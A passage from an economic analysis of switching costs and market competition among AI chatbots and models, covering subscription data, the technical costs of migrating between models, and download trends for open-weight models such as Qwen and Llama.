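where u_A and u_B are the benefits of each service alone, after subtracting its price. Γ is positive if the services complement each other and negative if they are substitutes. A person may value both highly for the same underlying reason, so the model lets u_A and u_B rise and fall together across people.

Records that follow the same people over time help to separate the two explanations. Suppose someone pays for ChatGPT in half of all months and for Claude in half. If neither service affects the value of the other, and nothing else links the two payments, the person should pay for both in about a quarter of months. The services are probably complements if the person pays for both more often than that, and probably substitutes if the person usually drops one when taking up the other.

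People differed much more in how much they valued AI overall than in which company they preferred. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between consumers' preferences for OpenAI and for Anthropic, where 1 would mean the two moved together perfectly. As the models improved, consumers increasingly treated the services as substitutes, and paying for more than one became less common. Consistent with this, Caoui estimates that the value of being free to choose any company's model for each question, instead of sticking with one company, fell from 1.22 units in 2024 to 1.14 in 2025.

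*What is Generative AI Worth?* supports the idea that people are attached to AI in general. In its survey experiments, American adults said how much money they would need to give up chatbots for a month. The average among users rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, but the median in 2026 was only $11.40. The typical user therefore values a month of access to all chatbots at less than the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus, which helps explain why so few people pay.

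Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the other company's customers were about 25% more likely than usual to start paying for the releasing company's products that month, and 23% more likely the following month. If 4 in 100 would normally have started paying, a 25% increase means 5 did. Some may have kept paying their first company too. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 in February 2026, and the number of people paying it tripled between January and April.

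Subscribers also seem very sensitive to price. According to 凤凰网, the estimated elasticity of demand is about −4.6, which news reports translate into a 46% loss of subscribers after a 10% price increase. But elasticities describe small changes, and the simple choice equation used earlier gives a loss of about 37%. The estimate probably depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions, because the main plans cost almost the same ($20 a month at OpenAI and $17 at Anthropic, according to CBS News). Even if the true elasticity were half as large, it would be hard to reconcile with strong lock-in.

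### What card records leave out

People who stop paying for ChatGPT can keep using the free version with the same account, so a cancelled subscription doesn't show that they have left the product. Egan and colleagues treat low retention as a sign of low switching costs, but many of those who cancel may have decided that the free version is good enough. The increase in switching when new models come out is better evidence of low switching costs, because those customers started paying a rival.

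The records also exclude accounts that employers pay for. Someone whose office provides Claude has less reason to buy it at home. If they cancelled a personal plan, they would look like a lost customer. Faisal notes that purchases through Apple's and Google's app stores may be missing. A person who starts paying with a card from another bank could also seem to have cancelled.

To reduce this last problem, the researchers limited their main analysis to months in which a consumer made at least 20 card transactions, which suggests that the records include the person's main card (Nordqvist 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). This reduced the sample to 82 million consumers. The payments company Fiserv supplied the data. One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, and two sit on its advisory council without pay, though the company has no obvious interest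 in which chatbot succeeds.

### People who use several chatbots

Using a second chatbot is easy when both are free. In a small 2026 survey of mostly tech-savvy people, 82% used two or more AI assistants, though the share is probably lower among the general public. Many people can use several free chatbots even as fewer pay for more than one. As each service becomes more capable, a subscriber has less reason to pay for a second but can still use the second one's free version for a particular job.

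The card records suggest that paying customers as a group are moving away from holding several AI subscriptions. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes the lawyer Jonathan Gropper, who compares people with several subscriptions to a mechanic who owns more than one type of screwdriver. His comparison may describe heavy users well.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, from the University of Maryland, examined worldwide app-store data for seven major assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little evidence that one leading app took users from another. Downloads are a weak test of this, however, because someone with ChatGPT installed could add Gemini and gradually move to it without reducing ChatGPT's downloads. The paid market may also work differently, because a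 second subscription costs money.

People who already pay for two services can drop either one without learning a new product. YipitData followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% were paying only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT, a ratio of about five to one. Among all paying consumers in April, OpenAI had led by nearly five to one.

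This group is unusual because many had probably started with ChatGPT and added Claude because they already preferred it for some of their work. Claude 4.6 also came out during the period. But they had used both products, and their ChatGPT subscriptions did not keep them from leaving. They were also somewhat quicker to cancel ChatGPT than people who paid only for ChatGPT (72.5% still had it after six months, compared with 80.4%), as one would expect if having a second supplier makes it easier to leave the first.

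### Defaults and bundling

Google builds Gemini into its other products, an advantage that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can easily match. This leads more people to try Gemini, and it may also make Gemini more useful to them because it can work with the other Google products they use. Lisa reports that in early 2026 Google began to roll out Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search activity.

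The first of these effects is about access, while the second can create a switching cost. A person who has connected years of email to Gemini would lose something by moving to a chatbot that could not read that email. Arena voters get no benefit from such connections, so blind votes should understate Gemini's appeal to people who use Google's other products.

So far, Google's reach seems to have brought in many users without making paying customers stay. The Gemini app remained behind ChatGPT even with a billion monthly users, and 林's article on that milestone put its traffic at less than half of ChatGPT's. Google also had the lowest one-year retention of the four companies in the card records. Those records are not a fair test of Personal Intelligence, because they end in April 2026 and everyone the researchers could follow for a full year had subscribed before the feature existed. A default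 may also lead people with little interest to subscribe, and they would be quick to cancel.

Surveys suggest that ChatGPT's fame outweighs Google's advantage in distribution. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT led in brand recall and in how likely people were to choose it, with Gemini a strong second. Most consumers picked ChatGPT when they had a choice. But surveys that ask which chatbot people would pick may understate how much defaults matter, because people can use an assistant built into a phone or office program without really choosing it.

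Internet Explorer took off only once reviewers rated it as highly as Netscape, which suggests that defaults could matter more as chatbots become harder to tell apart. Voters already considered Gemini at least as good as ChatGPT in mid-2025, and Gemini's audience has grown a great deal since then, but ChatGPT still leads.

### Why the vote winner is not the market leader

Caoui's estimates for mid-2025 rank Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 at a similar level. Yet OpenAI had almost five times as many paying American consumers as Anthropic in April 2026. If consumers chose only on the quality of the answers, the three companies should have had roughly similar numbers of users. In the choice equation, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic equals about 1.6 units, or 270 Arena points. For answer quality alone to explain that lead, OpenAI's models would have had to win about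 83% of blind votes against Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, because the votes are older than the payments and some people pay for both, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Price does not explain the gap either, since both companies offer a free version and their main paid plans cost about the same. Better access might explain why Google has so many more users than its brand alone would attract, but not why OpenAI is ahead.

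OpenAI keeps its subscribers longer than Anthropic does, but most of its 4.8 to 1 lead must come from signing up more people. At the rates in the table, a new OpenAI subscriber makes about 7.4 payments in the first year and a new Anthropic subscriber about 5.8, a ratio of 1.3. Even if subscribers kept leaving for years at the rates seen late in the first year, the ratio would rise only to about 1.7.

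Most people paying for AI in 2026 were also new subscribers. According to PNC, the share of households with an AI subscription grew by 155% in a year. Even if nobody had cancelled, about 60% of the paying households would have started within that year. At OpenAI's retention rate of 45%, over 80% would have. These customers had no paid subscription to give up, so the switching costs of leaving one cannot explain why they chose OpenAI.

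A company's earlier popularity best predicts whether consumers choose it, mainly because popularity attracts new customers. ChatGPT became famous first, which fits well with Katz and Shapiro's point about popular brands. Capability better predicts changes in the market, such as Anthropic's growth after Claude 4.6. In early 2026, a forecaster using only blind votes would have greatly overestimated Anthropic's size, and one using only past market share would have missed that it was about to triple.

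Payment data may understate the role of habit, because people often use a chatbot for free before they pay for it. Someone who buys a subscription after two years of using free ChatGPT appears in the card records as a new customer, despite already being used to the product. To separate habit from fame, researchers would need to see which chatbot people choose first, and whether those who start with a different one, perhaps because it came with their phone, later move to ChatGPT.

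## What changing models costs in practice

Payment records and usage logs show who stayed with a model, but not the switching costs they would have faced by leaving. Researchers have measured some of these costs directly by giving one model the prompts, instructions or memory built up with another. They have also studied what customers did when a developer withdrew the model they were using.

A customer who changes models may have to rewrite prompts, set up agents again, repeat any fine-tuning and leave stored conversations behind. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also lists access permissions for tools and in-house tests designed around one model's behaviour as switching costs. A company may also need a new security review, and its staff may be used to the old model or fond of it. The technical switching costs are much better measured than the others.

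### How much code has to change

Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and all requests to those versions fail after the shutdown date. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that programmers made because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring a model. The table gives medians for 3,931 changes.

| What the application uses | Number of changes | Files changed | Lines added |
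|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Search through stored documents | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| A fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Two people checked 300 of these changes by hand and judged 62% to be real migrations. Among those, prompt-only applications still needed about 7 new lines, while the other three types needed between 224 and 411. So the gap between simple and complex applications is real, but the ranking among the complex ones is uncertain.

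Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. When a developer retires a model, any version a customer fine-tuned from it stops working too, and lines of code don't count the work of training and testing a new one. Even a long edit may have taken little human time, since 43% of the changes credited an AI coding assistant as co-author.

Most programmers just replaced the old model's name with the new one. Only about 8% changed a prompt and 4.5% mentioned running tests, so switching took little work but left them unaware of what they might have lost. Xu and Wu (2026) measured such losses in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* for upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 test questions 50 times and counted the newer model as worse on a question if the success rate clearly fell by at least 20 percentage points. In every comparison, the newer model was worse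 on between 4.4% and 15% of the questions, even when the average score rose. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither very easy nor impossible for the models, so routine work should suffer less.

Much of the damage was to formatting. After the move from GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell 3.9 points under strict marking, but only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice any change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

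### Prompts written for another model

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used automated search to find the best prompt for each of several models, then tested the models with each other's prompts. On a set of programming problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.3% with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.4% with its own. Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% with GPT-5's prompt and 79.5% with its own, while GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points lower with Llama's prompt than with its own.

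These losses are relative to the new model's best performance, not the old model's performance, so a customer who moves to a stronger model may still get better results with the same prompt. Automated search also fits a prompt to one model's quirks more closely than most people would, so ordinary prompts may transfer better.

Other experiments found smaller average losses, with a few bad failures. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) ran eleven models with one another's prompts, and accuracy averaged 1.4% lower than without them. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested four prompts that had helped Google's Gemma 3 12B with its weakest group of examples. None of the gains held on two other models, and some turned into losses. But in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles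 from 14.5% to 17.6%. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, although one failed on all five.

A customer can't tell in advance which prompts will fail on a new model, so much of the cost of moving them is testing. Some companies have to do this work repeatedly. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search company Tursio reworked its prompts as OpenAI replaced one GPT model with another.

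### Whether agents raise the cost

An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its work and carries out its actions. Some people expect agents to bring lock-in back, because companies build so much around the model. The strongest-looking evidence comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which reports programming tests with two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with one and 34% with the other, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%.

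A harness creates lock-in only if it suits one model better than another. Both models lost 34 points with the worse harness, so a company using it would have had a good reason to change harness but no extra reason to keep either model.

The fit between model and harness seems to have a modest effect on success among good general-purpose harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three harnesses and found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Token use, and therefore cost, varied more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with all three. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose some of the expected saving if its harness suits that model badly.

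*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with four models and found that the best harness depended on the model and the task, though OpenCode was best overall. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were faster in the harnesses made for them than in a simple neutral one, but solved fewer tasks.

The instructions a company writes for its agents are harder to move. Developers often store them as "skills", files that explain how to do a particular kind of job. *SkillRevise* (2026) gave skills produced with GPT-5.5 to four other models, using 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement that each model got from these skills.

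| Model | Success without skills | With GPT-5.5's skills | With skills revised for the model | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 58% | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 47% | 67% | 54% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 28% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 11% | 19% | 46% | 25% |

A company leaving GPT-5.5 for Opus would have kept most of the benefit of its instructions, but one leaving for Kimi would have had to rewrite them to get much benefit. Switching costs therefore depend on which model a company moves to, and here they were higher for the open-weight models than for Opus. This difference would protect an expensive closed model more against cheap rivals than against another expensive one.

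Guidance may transfer better between models from the same developer. In *SkillSentry* (2026), which seems to have tested transfers between two Claude models and between two GPT models, agents using the other model's guidance did 94% as well as agents using their own. This figure slightly overstates how well the guidance transferred, because the agents could do many of the tasks without any. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 57% of the time without guidance, about 70% with the other model's guidance and 74% with its own, so the transferred guidance provided roughly three-quarters of the improvement.

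Results also depend on which model wrote the skills and how. In *SkillCraft* (2026), skills written by Claude worked every time on all four models tested, though on only eight tasks. *OpenSkill* (2026) moved skills from Claude Opus 4.6 to weaker models, which did worse with the skills produced by one writing method than with no skills.

Keeping agents to their rules after a model change looks easier. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that how often an agent obeyed its standing rules under pressure changed by at most 3.3 percentage points when the model changed.

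### Memory and unfinished work

Chatbots and agents store information about their users and past work, and a new model may use it less effectively than the model that stored it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model stored information from 48 invented histories, then answered questions using its own records and the other model's.

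When the models stored facts in a fixed format, with separate entries for the project, the type of fact and its value, accuracy barely depended on which model had stored them. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points or fell by 13.3, depending on the direction of the switch. Qwen probably took better notes than Llama, since its notes kept 86% of the necessary facts in a preliminary check, compared with 65% for Llama's. Changing models may therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on what the old model wrote down.

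Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes. Working only from the notes, they never got the new model back to 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. With the original histories, they did so in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the move. This matters for tools that import memory from a rival chatbot. A summary written by the old chatbot can't contain anything that chatbot failed to record, so an export of the full conversations would preserve more.

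Changing models in the middle of a job causes a different problem, because the new model picks up habits from the record of earlier work. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a series of shopping, travel or research tasks and another finish it. Strong models generally did worse after taking over from weak ones than when they did the whole job alone. Weak models did better after taking over from strong ones, and one gained about 35 percentage points in the shopping tasks. The pattern held even when the first model's earlier results matched what the second would have achieved.

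Replacing the full record with a summary helped the stronger models, but they still performed worse than they did without a switch. This gives a company replacing a weak model a reason to let running jobs finish on the old model and use the new one for new jobs.

### Contracts and habits

Cloud contracts can tie a company to a seller rather than to a model. A company that has promised to spend a certain amount with Amazon in return for a discount has a reason to buy its AI there too. But the big cloud companies sell models from several developers, so the contract may exclude some models and still let the company switch among the rest.

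Staff also have to learn how to get good results from a new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) studied people who received a better image generator, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Nearly half of the improvement in their results came from changes they made to their prompts. When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them, the benefit of the better model shrank by 58%. People who keep their old prompting habits may therefore see only part of what a new model can do and conclude that it isn't worth the trouble.

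### What makes moving easier

Shared API formats and routers such as OpenRouter can make the simplest model changes take almost no work, but only 3% of the changes in Kim's data were to code that already used a router or something similar. Another 4% added one, which took a median of 164 new lines.

Applications with a router needed a median of 20 new lines to repair, compared with 8 for those without. Kim concludes that having a router makes the repair smaller, but these medians don't support that. The applications with routers were probably more complicated to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show whether routers help.

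The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives models a common way to connect to tools such as databases and calendars. A company can build a connection once and use it with several models, but it still has to set up passwords and access rules in each new product. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* therefore counts the protocol's configuration as a switching cost.

Software can also adapt prompts automatically. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automated translation matched prompts written by human experts and needed 97% less manual revision. The meaning of the instructions carried over reliably, but output formats and each provider's own conventions needed separate work. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that exact formatting is easy to break. Wang and colleagues report that their tool improved o3's results by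 27% on one set of agent tasks and 39% on another, compared with reusing the old prompt.

### Customers who had to move

When a developer retires a model, its customers have to choose another. A developer's new models accept nearly the same requests as its old ones, so AI developers have mostly avoided the incompatibility that seems to have lost IBM its advantage with owners of its old computers. Of the 2,236 changes in Kim's data that named a new model, only 8% were complete moves to another developer, while 16% added a second developer and kept the first.

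If each programmer could choose between their current developer and two otherwise equal rivals, a 92% chance of staying would make past use worth about 3.1 units in the choice equation. This is best read as an upper limit on switching costs, because the programmers originally chose their developer and may still have preferred it. The share that left was 7% both among programmers who reported that something had broken and among those who did not.

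Kim estimates that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. The median delay across all the matched changes was 39 days. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and its customers were late 89% of the time. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its interfaces, only about 14% were late. Some of the late migrations were probably in hobby projects that nobody was using, but a forecaster should still expect many small customers to stay with a version until its last day and then move to its successor.

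Large companies may search more widely. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, chose a successor when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint first excluded models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability, which left eleven. It then dropped two open-weight models from OpenAI because they could not reliably produce the required output format. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem at first, but a few examples in the prompt fixed it.

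Claude Haiku 4.5, the obvious successor, gave the most accurate answers of the finalists, but Verint chose Qwen for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for jobs that involved files. Qwen was cheaper and available in all four overseas regions on Verint's list, whereas Haiku was available in only one. Both chosen models were more accurate than the old one, so Verint chose on price and availability among models that were good enough.

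The old prompt also worked well with Nova. The team tried to improve it by hand and with automated tools, but saw no clear improvement. Testing took more effort, including a manual review of 146 sample answers by three people. That is little work for a product of this size, but Verint has more than a dozen AI products and expects to replace their models about once a year.

A company may also switch models voluntarily if the saving is large enough. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If so, Lindy must have expected the switch to cost less than it would save.

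OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows a different kind of attachment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These users had lost no money or saved conversations and had nothing to set up again, so their protest is better evidence of taste than of an ordinary switching cost. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates how many people liked the model, because free users could not choose it.

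### Which users face high costs

Surveys suggest that most companies already use several models. For *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) surveyed a Harvard institute's mailing list and got 323 usable replies, a response rate of 0.5%. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80% said their organisation used more than one, and 38% said four or more. By contrast, 53% of those asked about cloud computing said theirs used a single provider. The paper names no sponsor. Three of the four authors work for Charles River Associates and had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research.

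The entrepreneur Messer (2026) gives a newer figure in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reporting that the share of large companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. This figure deserves less weight than the Harvard survey because it comes from an opinion article in which Messer urges companies to run dozens of models, an approach Messer also promotes commercially.

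The companies counted in either figure may still find it hard to switch. If the marketing department uses ChatGPT and the programmers use Claude, the company counts as using two models, but each group may be unprepared to use the other's. The Azure records suggest less flexibility than these figures do, since most firms that used a second model there sent it very little work.

In the measured cases, changing models took anything from replacing a name in a program to rebuilding much of an application. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain to a temporary loss of 26 percentage points. Switching is hardest for users with fine-tuned models, detailed agent instructions or software that depends on an exact output format. But whether these users stay also depends on how much they would save by leaving.

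Suppose a new model costs $1 less per million tokens and a company sends 1,000 requests a day. At the averages OpenRouter reported for October, those requests would total about 3.5 million tokens for a chatbot and about 86 million for an agent. Switching would save the company $3.50 a day on the chatbot and $86 a day on the agent. The company would recover a $1,000 cost of moving the chatbot in 286 days and a $10,000 cost of moving the agent in 116 days.

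Caching would reduce the agent's saving, but the example shows how agents can raise switching costs and still make customers more likely to switch. Customers with an elaborate set-up and little traffic have the most reason to stay. One example is a hospital that has fine-tuned and approved a model for one narrow job.

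## How open-weight models are copied and built upon

People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if its developer withdraws it, whereas customers of a closed model have to switch when the developer retires it. They can also run the model without going through its developer or a marketplace like OpenRouter, so much of its use doesn't appear in usage logs. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, mainly downloads, derivative models, and scans for computers whose owners have left a model open to the internet.

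### What downloads and derivatives measure

The main source of open-weight models is Hugging Face, a website that hosted almost 3 million of them in August 2026. It counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, even if the request is automated. For example, hardly anyone uses Meta's old OPT-125M, but vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads it whenever vLLM's developers test their code.

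Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove such traffic. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Models from before 2023 still had implausibly high download counts, so for most results the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. This filter also removes downloads by people who still prefer a two-year-old model, so these results can't show how long people keep using a model.

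A derivative takes some effort to make, so it is better evidence that somebody chose the base model. People who upload one to Hugging Face can name its parent in a label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these labels to build family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct descendants, and the other 128 models descend from two of those. The maker of a base model may therefore have little influence over which versions of it spread.

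Derivative counts have faults too. The labels are voluntary, companies keep many derivatives private, and one enthusiast can upload dozens of compressed copies. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, attribute most of a June 2024 jump in Qwen derivatives to spam.

### Who gets the credit for a download

Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, according to Longpre and colleagues. Their share then fell as hobbyists and online groups adapted image generators, and downloads became less concentrated. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around Chinese models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%.

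Both shares look small because individual users and international online groups, many of which repackage other people's models, had more than half of the downloads. Three groups that mostly convert models into more convenient formats had over 22%, so a download of a converted Qwen model may be credited to the converter rather than to Alibaba. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States from the same project, with far fewer downloads credited to users and online groups. China still leads in that count, but by 16 points instead of one.

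Lambert and Brand avoid part of this problem by tracking only about 1,500 prominent language models and crediting each to the company that released it. By March 2026, they counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Lambert campaigns for more American investment in open models, and a Chinese lead supports his case, but Chinese models also lead in Hugging Face's own figures. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2.05 billion Hugging Face downloads in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

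Alibaba advertises 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes this as six months of downloads, while CCPIT describes it as a running total that includes other websites, such as China's ModelScope. In either case, the figure is not comparable with those for Google and Meta.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

In 2024, people building on an open-weight language model usually started with Meta's Llama, but a year later they usually started with Qwen. The dates below come from Lambert and Brand.

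| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The French company Mistral peaks at 57% of new derivatives |
| August 2024 | Meta peaks at 44% of new derivatives, a month after releasing Llama 3.1 |
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 puts China ahead of the United States among open models on Chatbot Arena |
| April 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen 3 and Meta releases Llama 4 |
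| May 2025 | Qwen settles at 40% or more of new derivatives |
| August 2025 | Llama is no longer among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter |
| September 2025 | Qwen passes Llama in total downloads |
| February 2026 | Qwen has 69% of new derivatives and Meta 11% |

Llama led in both downloads and derivatives at the end of 2024, so a forecaster relying on past use would have wrongly expected it to stay ahead. Total downloads were especially slow to show the shift to Chinese models. Chinese models were 80 million downloads behind American ones in March 2025 and 23 million ahead by August, so they must have been gaining about 20 million a month while their total was still behind. The share of new derivatives showed the shift earlier, because it reflects what people are currently choosing.

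Capability rankings correctly pointed to China as the source of the most downloaded open models, but to DeepSeek rather than Qwen. DeepSeek V3 was the top open model on Chatbot Arena nine months before Qwen passed Llama in downloads, but it is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen has 44% of downloads in that range, while DeepSeek leads only among models above 250 billion. A ranking that compared models of the sizes people could run would have been more useful.

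Hugging Face attributes Qwen's success to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The evidence is strongest for the range of sizes. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Llama 3 also came in small sizes, but the smallest Llama 4 had 109 billion parameters, so Meta's new generation had no model that suited people with modest hardware.

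Licence terms are a weaker explanation for which models spread. Llama rose to the top despite the conditions Meta attaches to it, and Mistral lost its early lead although it had released its popular models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba restricted the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to non-commercial use, but it still had 89 million downloads by May 2026. Many developers also seem to pay little attention to licences. Laufer and colleagues found that when developers gave a derivative a different licence from its parent's, they tended to replace restrictive terms, such as Llama 3's, with permissive ones, sometimes in violation of the parent's licence.

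Frequent releases helped Qwen, but Mistral's downloads stagnated even though it also kept releasing models. The popular programs for running models worked with both, so tool support probably made switching easy without favouring either. Volunteers also did much of the conversion work for Qwen's developer, Alibaba. Of 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, Alibaba had published only 54.

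Meta's large installed base did little to spread Llama 4. In May 2026, older Llama models were among the ten most downloaded in five of the seven size classes that Lambert and Brand use, but no Llama 4 model made the top ten in any class. Buyers of closed models mostly upgraded with the same supplier, whereas users of open-weight models kept using the old Llamas, and many switched to other developers for newer models.

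### What people run on their own machines

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for computers exposed this way over 293 days, mostly in 2025, and found 175,108 in 130 countries (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*).

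Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, an older generation of Google's open models. The order was the same whether the researchers counted computers, sightings or days online. Many people had not replaced Gemma2 with Gemma 3, which had come out in March 2025. Ollama labels models by their internal design, so the "llama" count includes some models that Meta didn't make, such as Mistral 7B, and exaggerates Meta's position.

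Nearly half of all the computers had models from at least two families. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 computers, or 52% of those with more than one family. The average number of models per computer rose from three in March to four by the autumn. A Llama user needs only some disk space to add Qwen and doesn't have to delete Llama. Because users can keep old models this easily, a model's presence on a computer is weak evidence that anyone still uses it.

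Hardware limited owners' choice of models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of the computers. About 72% of the formats in which owners stored models used roughly 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality.

Scans for AI models exposed to the internet find very different numbers of computers. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* compares about 25,000 in April 2026 with the 1,139 that the security group Cisco Talos found in September 2025, and calls this a 22-fold increase. Most of the difference is probably due to method. SentinelLABS, whose scans also covered September 2025, saw 36% of its computers only once but about 23,000 repeatedly. The April figure is therefore close to the number already online regularly in 2025. All these scans miss models behind company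 firewalls, so they represent hobbyists and careless administrators better than large businesses.

### How long old models last

Estimates of how long an open-weight model stays popular range from weeks to years because they measure different things. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average. Its source is *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which studied comments and proposed changes on the pages of 1.12 million models. Most models had none. Among the rest, discussion usually died out quickly, though some groups moved together to another model and a few stayed for a long time. The six-week figure therefore measures how long people discuss a model, and they may use it for years without commenting.

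Models can stay popular downloads for years. None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2026 dated from that year, and 13 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire. Some may be even older, because Hugging Face dated everything uploaded before 2 March 2022 to that day. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. Replacing it carries a switching cost because a database's owner must recalculate the numbers for every stored document. But automated systems also download it constantly, and download counts don't show how much each cause contributes.

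Better, free successors to older language models have often failed to displace them. The figures below are Lambert and Brand's totals for 23 May 2026, divided by months since each model's release.

| Model | Released | Total downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 152 million | 7 million |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 134 million | 7 million |
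| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 63 million | 5 million |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | September 2024 | 175 million | 9 million |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | April 2025 | 39 million | 3 million |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct | September 2024 | 43 million | 2 million |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | April 2025 | 108 million | 8 million |

Qwen 2.5 had more downloads per month than Qwen 3 at the two larger of the three sizes compared, even though Qwen 3 was newer, free and from the same company. At the smallest size, Qwen 3 had more. Downloads by automated tests may explain part of both results. These monthly figures are also lifetime averages, which can hide a recent decline.

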